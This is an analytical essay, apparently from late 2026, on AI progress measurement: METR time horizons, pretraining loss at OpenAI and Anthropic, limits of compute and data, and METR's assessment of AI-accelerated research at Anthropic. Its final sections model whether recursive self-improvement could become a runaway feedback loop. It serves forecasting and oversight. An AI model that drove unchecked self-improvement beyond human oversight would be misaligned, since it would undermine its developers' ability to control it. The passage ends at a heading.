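The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's new task set, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes in August, so the best horizon in early June was about 160 minutes. That gives:

ceiling ≈ 2 × 160 minutes = 320 minutes, or about 5.3 hours

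Claude Opus 4.5 reached that ceiling in November 2025. Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double the ceiling, and Mythos Preview had one of about 16 hours, triple the ceiling. The result is similar on the old task set, where the horizon in June 2025 was about 100 minutes and the ceiling about 200. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December, two months before the paper appeared, but Ge and colleagues' data stopped one model earlier.

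The time horizons alone are not quite conclusive, because the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is also 5.3 hours. The ECI provides a separate check. A logistic curve's proportional growth has halved by the inflection point and keeps falling, so the time horizon should have doubled much more slowly after June 2025. By the rule of thumb, ECI gains should have shrunk too, but they were 14.8 points a year before August 2025 and 14.9 after it. Together, the two measures make a plateau starting in mid-2025 very unlikely.

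The product of two curves is harder to test because, according to Ge and colleagues, it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The last model in their data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 173 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, as in the old trend, it would reach about 6.4 hours by then. The reasoning term would be halfway to its ceiling, so if the base term had almost levelled off, the horizon could at most double again, to about 13 hours. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon is above that limit, but it was measured on the new task set, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. A difference that large could account for the excess.

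The timing is a better test. In this model too, proportional growth slows before the inflection point, so the ECI should have been rising more slowly by June 2026. Epoch AI's data showed no sign of that, and neither OpenAI's figure nor METR's update in November indicates a plateau later in the year. Base models also kept improving after November 2024. The best score among models without reasoning rose from 134.3 in October 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, although some growth can continue after an inflection point.

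Two parts of the argument hold up. A close fit to an exponential is weak evidence that the trend will continue. METR makes a related point about S-curves, which is that when the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues' fit is an example, since new models doubled and then tripled its ceiling within months.

The other is the idea that progress comes from a succession of technologies. Epoch AI's best fit also has separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and speech recognition and Go each stalled until researchers found a better method. If gains from reasoning level off and nothing replaces it, growth could slow sharply. The failed dates show only that this had not happened by late 2026.

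### Software tests and real jobs

METR's charts have also drawn the opposite criticism, that they overstate what models can do now. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the tasks are much tidier than real work. A program can score all of them, none involves other people or agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few penalize a single mistake. METR itself lists these differences, and found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

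The results also cover only a few fields. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and everyday computer use. The trends were similarly exponential, but the time horizons were very different, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar. By Naam's account, Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours, a quarter of its horizon at 50%. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon at 99% would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The trends at 50% and 80% have been similar, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend from a lower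 starting point.

Figures from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them without further help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends even more on the kind of work than on its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. By broader category, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The spread between kinds of work is several times the 11 points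 between the two task lengths, so a single time horizon leaves out much of what determines whether an agent will succeed.

### Naam's objection and the best reply

In November 2026 Naam used these figures to argue that the charts are badly misleading about real work. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

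The best explanation for the size of the gap is that METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, while OpenAI estimates the time for its own research work. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four.

Tasks that no agent could complete also lower the 80% horizon a great deal. Suppose 15% of requests are too vague to carry out, or fail because a tool breaks. To reach 80% overall, the agent must succeed at 94% of the rest. With β equal to 1, its 80% horizon then falls from a quarter to a sixteenth of its 50% horizon on workable tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, but the right size of the adjustment is uncertain.

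A constant gap would also only delay progress. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a little under two years at 131 days each. The reply is weaker against the claim that the gap is widening, because timing people differently or including a fixed share of impossible tasks would not slow the growth.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives these horizons:

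| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's recent trend but faster than its original seven-month trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which supports Naam, but it is much less certain because both of its values lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. The agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the estimated curve suggests they still often failed at short ones.

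Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may also come from changes in what researchers delegate. The figures exaggerate progress if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, but understate it if they trusted the agents with harder or vaguer tasks as the models improved. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same set of past requests.

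Naam is right that a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean a model can reliably do two days of a researcher's work. But the objection does not show that progress on real work has stalled, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

Models fall further behind people on open-ended research. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In an earlier experiment, METR compared agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model, a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Each further 1% gain in speed cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. Given up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress,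 according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. METR estimated that agents made more progress than people for the same money only on small budgets, $3,300 at most.

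## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

General-purpose models improved rapidly in 2024 and 2025, although pretraining had almost stopped improving at OpenAI. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is one of the main sources of these models' ability. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. The loss barely changed between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then fell steeply in 2026. Anthropic published its own figures in December.

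### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss depends on p, the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct tokens at three successive points. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their mean, is 1.03 and the perplexity is 2.8. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from the token with a probability of 0.1.

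OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is in this field, the published values convert as follows:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 2.08 | 48% |

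These small differences multiply over a long text. Cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a particular 100-token passage about three million (e^15) times as probable. A better predictor is also a better compressor, because a program can use shorter codes for tokens the model expects. A million tokens would compress to about 179 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's loss and about 137 kilobytes at GPT-6.2 Astra's.

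Researchers measure loss on text held out of the training data, so that a model can't score well by memorising it. OpenAI uses part of its own internal codebase, so its figures measure how well a model predicts software code. OpenAI considers them a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of those models' training data.

### The reports of a wall

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of larger training runs, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

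OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as probably the largest model in the world. GPT-4.5 scored 69% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 31% for the first GPT-4 and 49% for GPT-4o. But it was expensive and did worse than other models on many tasks, according to Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost only tens of millions of dollars to train, performed nearly as well even without using its reasoning ability. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was only somewhat better than its best rivals despite about ten times the training compute.

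People inside the industry drew narrower conclusions. OpenAI's Mark Chen said GPT-4.5 had reached the benchmark scores the company expected from a model of its size. Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, pointed out that the reasoning model o1 was better at most problems, and concluded that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, though it was not dead. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI thought xAI had simply used its compute less efficiently than its competitors.

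The loss figures published later support Chen and McGrew. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly lower than GPT-4o's 0.904, so the larger run produced a better predictor. Under a power law, such gains get steadily more expensive, and in 2025 reinforcement learning offered larger gains for the same money.

### A flat stretch and a steep fall

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out its unreleased model. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. Other ways of fitting the trend put the recent fall at four to ten times the earlier rate.

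The early decline was slow, and much of it came in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when the loss fell by 0.08. It fell by only another 0.008, or about 0.004 a year, between GPT-4 and o3, which OpenAI released 25 months later.

The flat stretch in loss shows that OpenAI's main models had gained little ability from better prediction. Research on pretraining may have continued, since developers can use better methods to make a model cheaper at the same loss, and GPT-4o was much cheaper to use than the original GPT-4. Developers can also build several products on one pretrained model, which is probably why GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss.

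OpenAI attributes the fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation of its research. AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models. If the loss kept falling at METR's rate of 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it would reach 0.70 in two to three months and 0.68 in four. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further major capabilities in that range, though he doesn't know which.

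### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki had suggested using loss to set shared limits on development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The two companies measure loss on different text, so the Claude losses can be compared only with each other.

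| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. The larger pretraining run behind GPT-4.5 raised the score by only 10 points. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can finish. A 22-point gain would therefore make the time horizon about 21 times longer, and a 10-point gain four times longer.

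GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o with a fall in loss of 0.028. At that rate, getting the same 22-point gain through pretraining would have required a loss of about 0.84, which OpenAI's models did not reach until 2026. This estimate is crude, because a single pair of models can't establish the rate and GPT-4.5 may have differed from GPT-4o in more than pretraining. Regardless of the estimate, o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 and was far more capable.

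### How reinforcement learning adds ability

A pretrained model imitates text, including text by people who were guessing or wrong. Reinforcement learning instead rewards it for correct answers. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of such training environments.

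Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining to produce some successes it can reinforce. Suppose a pretrained model solves a type of problem in 10% of its attempts, usually when it happens to break the problem into parts. If each round of reinforcement learning doubled the odds of success, the model would succeed in 78% of attempts after five rounds. A model that succeeded once in a million attempts would provide almost nothing to reinforce. The original AlphaGo likewise learned from human games before self-play.

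The successful attempts are often long. A model that must answer 17 × 24 immediately has to find 408 in a single step, while a reasoning model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them. Each line it writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so it can do more computation on a hard problem, check its work and try another method if the first fails. OpenAI says that GPT-4 was its first model to use such intermediate steps productively, and that this led the company to train for the skill directly.

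None of this shows up in the loss. Researchers measure the loss on the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning changes it, and the model has to predict each token without first writing out any working. The loss therefore can't distinguish a model that reasons well when it can write out its steps from one that predicts text equally well but reasons worse.

Reinforcement learning may also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the website LessWrong, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Other commentators attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had earlier. The timing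 fits this explanation but doesn't rule out that the agents contributed.

### Faster pretraining without a faster index

In 2026 the mismatch between loss and capability reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times as fast as before, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that METR proposed on 5 December to explain this. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better prediction in some years and from better use of long outputs in others, so that overall capability rose fairly steadily.

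Kaplan's scores fit it. OpenAI's models gained 22 points, or 24 a year, in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. In the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, they gained another 27 points, or 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141. The first period includes a large one-off gain from introducing reasoning, so the slower rate afterwards doesn't by itself show that gains from reinforcement learning are running out. Better pretraining may also have made up for smaller gains from reinforcement learning, but the two can't be separated using these scores.

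Anthropic's loss has followed a smoother path:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss of the released models fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.031 a year from then to Fable 5.2. This acceleration is modest, and the later rate covers only five months. Including the unreleased model raises the recent rate to about 0.043, but this exaggerates the change because companies have their models for some time before releasing them. METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss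 had been so flat.

The capability scores of Anthropic's unreleased models have risen quickly. The best model scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. That is a gain of 10.5 points in three months, compared with Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models. Three models from one company are too few to establish a new trend, and Anthropic's index uses a slightly different scale, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9, compared with 162.5 on Epoch AI's. Still, there is no sign in these scores of a plateau at the end of 2026.

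### Could the fall be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in the newsletter thezvi, doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a little held-out text.

Random error from a small sample is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Suppose the difference between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1. On 10,000 independent tokens, the error in the average would be:

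1 / √10,000 = 0.01

Loss fell by 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 14 times the estimated error. Neighbouring tokens in code are related, so the true error would be larger than estimated, but probably not large enough to explain the fall. The gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could easily be chance.

A small sample may also be unrepresentative. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code in the style of its own codebase, they would predict the test better without improving as much elsewhere. This is less likely to be the main cause because Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same test, about the same as the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and well below GPT-4.5's. Microsoft had access to the test, so the check isn't fully independent.

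OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the rule that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the average loss per token would be higher for the same total loss. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.86 under the old tokenizer, and part of the flat stretch would be due to the tokenizer change.

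The change came too early to explain the fall in 2026. To produce the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra without any real improvement, another new tokenizer would have had to split the same code into about 19% more tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested that companies report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = loss / ln 2 × tokens / bytes

If a token averages four bytes, MAI-2's loss of 0.819 is about 0.30 bits per byte. Bits per byte doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text, but companies would still need to use the same text for their results to be comparable.

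### The unknown floor

No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason, and even a perfect model could only give each name its proper probability. A scaling law for loss therefore needs a floor, like the one Droppo and Elibol used for speech:

loss = floor + a · C^(−b)

Nobody knows the floor, or lowest possible loss, for OpenAI's codebase. It must be below the level where losses stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, since later models went well below that level. The size of the recent improvement depends on where the floor is. The table compares GPT-4, at 0.91, with GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, and counts only the loss above the floor.

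| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss, GPT-4 | Avoidable loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% |

If the floor is 0.6 and each new generation halves the avoidable loss, the next three models will have losses of about 0.68, 0.64 and 0.62. The improvements shrink from 0.08 to 0.04 and then 0.02, so the curve appears to reach a plateau, even though each model is twice as close to the floor as the one before.

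OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger increases in intelligence as models approach the floor. This is plausible, because a model learns the easy patterns in code first, and predicting the rest may require understanding what the program is for. The evidence so far is weak. Pachocki's main example is mathematics, where OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems once the loss reached about 0.76. As thezvi points out, other parts of the models were improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have been the cause.

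## Whether compute, data and research can keep up the pace

OpenAI's pretraining loss may still be well above its floor, but it will keep falling only if developers can add computing power or data, or find better methods. Computing power is growing more slowly than it did in 2023, and new human-written text is getting scarce. Better methods have mattered more than computing power in recent years, and AI now does much of the work of finding them. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly for this reason.

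### Chips, money and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but that slowdown isn't statistically significant. It could also be a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

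These figures count new capacity, so the total keeps rising even when additions stop growing. If additions had always grown 2.5-fold a year and then stayed at their latest quarterly level, total capacity would still grow by about 80% in the first year, 45% in the second and 31% in the third. If the boom in chip sales ended, the growth of computing power would therefore slow gradually over several years.

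Computing capacity at the largest data centres has grown faster than total additions. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1, which held the record in September 2024, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the time and 200,000 five months later.

Money may limit this growth first. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that, in the third quarter of that year, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations. The companies would then have to use their savings, borrow or sell shares. They can do so for years if investors expect AI to earn the money back, but spending could fall quickly if investors lose confidence.

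Electricity is a slower constraint. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Suppose it draws 30 gigawatts, computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and better chips cut the energy per operation by 30% a year. Electricity demand would then grow 1.75-fold a year and reach about 160 gigawatts in three years, roughly a third of the average electricity use of the United States. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so a shortage could slow the growth before then.

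Local opposition adds to the delays. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Companies can build elsewhere, so such votes probably raise costs and lengthen delays more than they limit the total amount built.

### Human text and its substitutes

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 to 1,000 trillion). The figure excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. The paper projected that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimate. If training sets doubled in size every year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in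 2028 and 1,000 trillion less than two years later.

Text written by models could replace some of the missing human text, but errors can build up as models learn from each other's output. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and later models wrote nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) kept the original human text and added each model's output to it. These models did not collapse, so the danger comes mainly from replacing human text rather than adding to it.

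Synthetic data is most useful where a program can check it. Naam points out that machines can generate unlimited training data for chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming, and can check almost perfectly whether it is correct. AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games, and reasoning models learn from their own successful attempts at problems. A shortage of human text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in mathematics or programming. It could matter more in fields such as history or management, where no program can check whether an answer is good.

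In *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, the podcaster Dwarkesh says that better data is arguably the main reason models have improved in the last few years. He leaves open whether models now learn more from each example or developers have given them more and better examples. The answer matters for robotics, where examples are expensive. He also suggests that models may eventually learn all they can from short practice tasks and might then have to learn on the job.

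### How much comes from better methods

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and estimate it by comparing models of equal ability from different years. If reaching a certain score took 6 × 10²⁵ training operations in 2025 and 10²⁵ in 2026, efficiency rose sixfold. Hippke's chess experiments used the same idea by running a newer engine at the speed of older computers.

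Few models have exactly equal scores, so researchers can instead fit a formula to many of them:

score = constant + k · log₁₀(training compute × efficiency)

Here k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Any rise in scores that compute can't explain counts as a gain in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that gain at about sixfold a year.

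This formula multiplies compute by efficiency. If the compute for leading models grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip capacity does, the combined growth would be 15-fold a year. The table shows how the yearly gain in scores would change if either slowed.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Combined | Gain in score, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 15-fold | 100% |
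| 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 9-fold | 81% |
| None | 6-fold | 6-fold | 66% |
| 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 5-fold | 59% |

By this estimate, if compute stopped growing, progress would continue at two thirds of its current pace. Kaplan likewise wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan says public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated compute by more for the newest models than for older ones, they attributed to compute some gains that came from better methods, and efficiency has risen more than sixfold a year.

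But the two inputs are linked, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of chips would therefore slow efficiency gains too, so the third row of the table is too optimistic. The sixfold figure also counts anything that raises scores without more training compute, including better data and longer reasoning when a model answers, so a shortage of good data could lower it.

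### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers at AI companies now use AI for much of their work. Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in more than 90% of it, according to *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026). *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers do. These figures don't measure how much faster the models improve as a result.

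METR tried to measure that directly. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz says Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

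METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

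The dependence on unreleased models helps explain why Epoch AI's index shows no similar change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that, based on released models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed except for a single jump with Claude Mythos.

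METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but considers this estimate very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up in reinforcement learning at the time.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company equally. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s:

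overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s equal to 12 and f equal to 0.55, the overall speed-up is 2. A twelvefold gain on just over half the work is therefore compatible with METR's estimate if the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, makes a similar distinction. Its author guessed that AI was speeding up Anthropic staff's labour only about 1.55 times.

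METR's method could exaggerate the change, because its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which models do better than on open-ended work, and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. Staff told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

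METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it had little confidence in this finding.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

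Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It has also criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026 METR found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that automated research posed very low risk, and in November it said that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration.

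### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

If better AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models could speed it up again. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, and some expect it to produce a runaway increase in ability. In September 2026 Naam argued that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research.

A simplified version of the loop shows what this means. Suppose better chips or a new idea improve AI by 10%, and the improved AI then finds a further gain r times as large, which leads to another, and so on:

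total gain = 10% · (1 + r + r² + …) = 10% / (1 − r), if r is below 1

If r is 0.5, the initial 10% grows to 20% and stops. If r is 1 or more, the gains continue indefinitely. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so the initial 10% grows only to between 11% and 12.5%.

Naam's figure is so low because he finds diminishing returns at every step from more AI to better AI. His main evidence comes from OpenAI, where each researcher's token use grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments increase as a power of tokens, the exponent is:

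log 1.6 / log 124 ≈ 0.1

At that exponent, doubling the number of experiments takes about a thousand times as many tokens. Longer training and longer reasoning also bring smaller and smaller gains, and the losses compound from one step to the next. If each of two steps passes on 40% of a gain, the two together pass on only 16%.

Other researchers assume much higher returns. Naam cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the labour would raise output by only 7%. Most of the disagreement about a runaway loop comes from different assumptions about this exponent.

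Naam thinks large groups of agents face especially steep diminishing returns, at least on hard problems. The best evidence against his view is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much each additional one contributed. One way to measure that would be to repeat the run with 1,000 agents.

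The evidence from OpenAI is weaker than it looks, because the number of experiments is a poor measure of research. Agents may have used the extra tokens to choose better experiments, write more reliable code or analyse results. The number of experiments also depends on how much compute OpenAI sets aside for them, and using more tokens doesn't increase that amount.

METR's estimates allow another rough calculation. If gains from outside the loop arrive steadily, the loop multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − r). Anthropic's pace was about 2 times its old rate, and 80% of the increase came from AI, so without AI it would have been about 1.2:

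r = 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4

The same calculation gives 0.18 at the low end of METR's range and 0.53 at the high end, so the whole range is below 1. AI's help at Anthropic therefore appears stronger than Naam's model implies, although the low end agrees with the model. The calculation assumes that the loop has settled, which is doubtful while AI takes over more of the work every month. A value below 1 in October 2026 is good evidence against a runaway loop at that time but little evidence about 2028.

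Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can speed up progress a lot while compute and other inputs keep growing. Naam himself expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion.

### The AI100 panel's case against scaling

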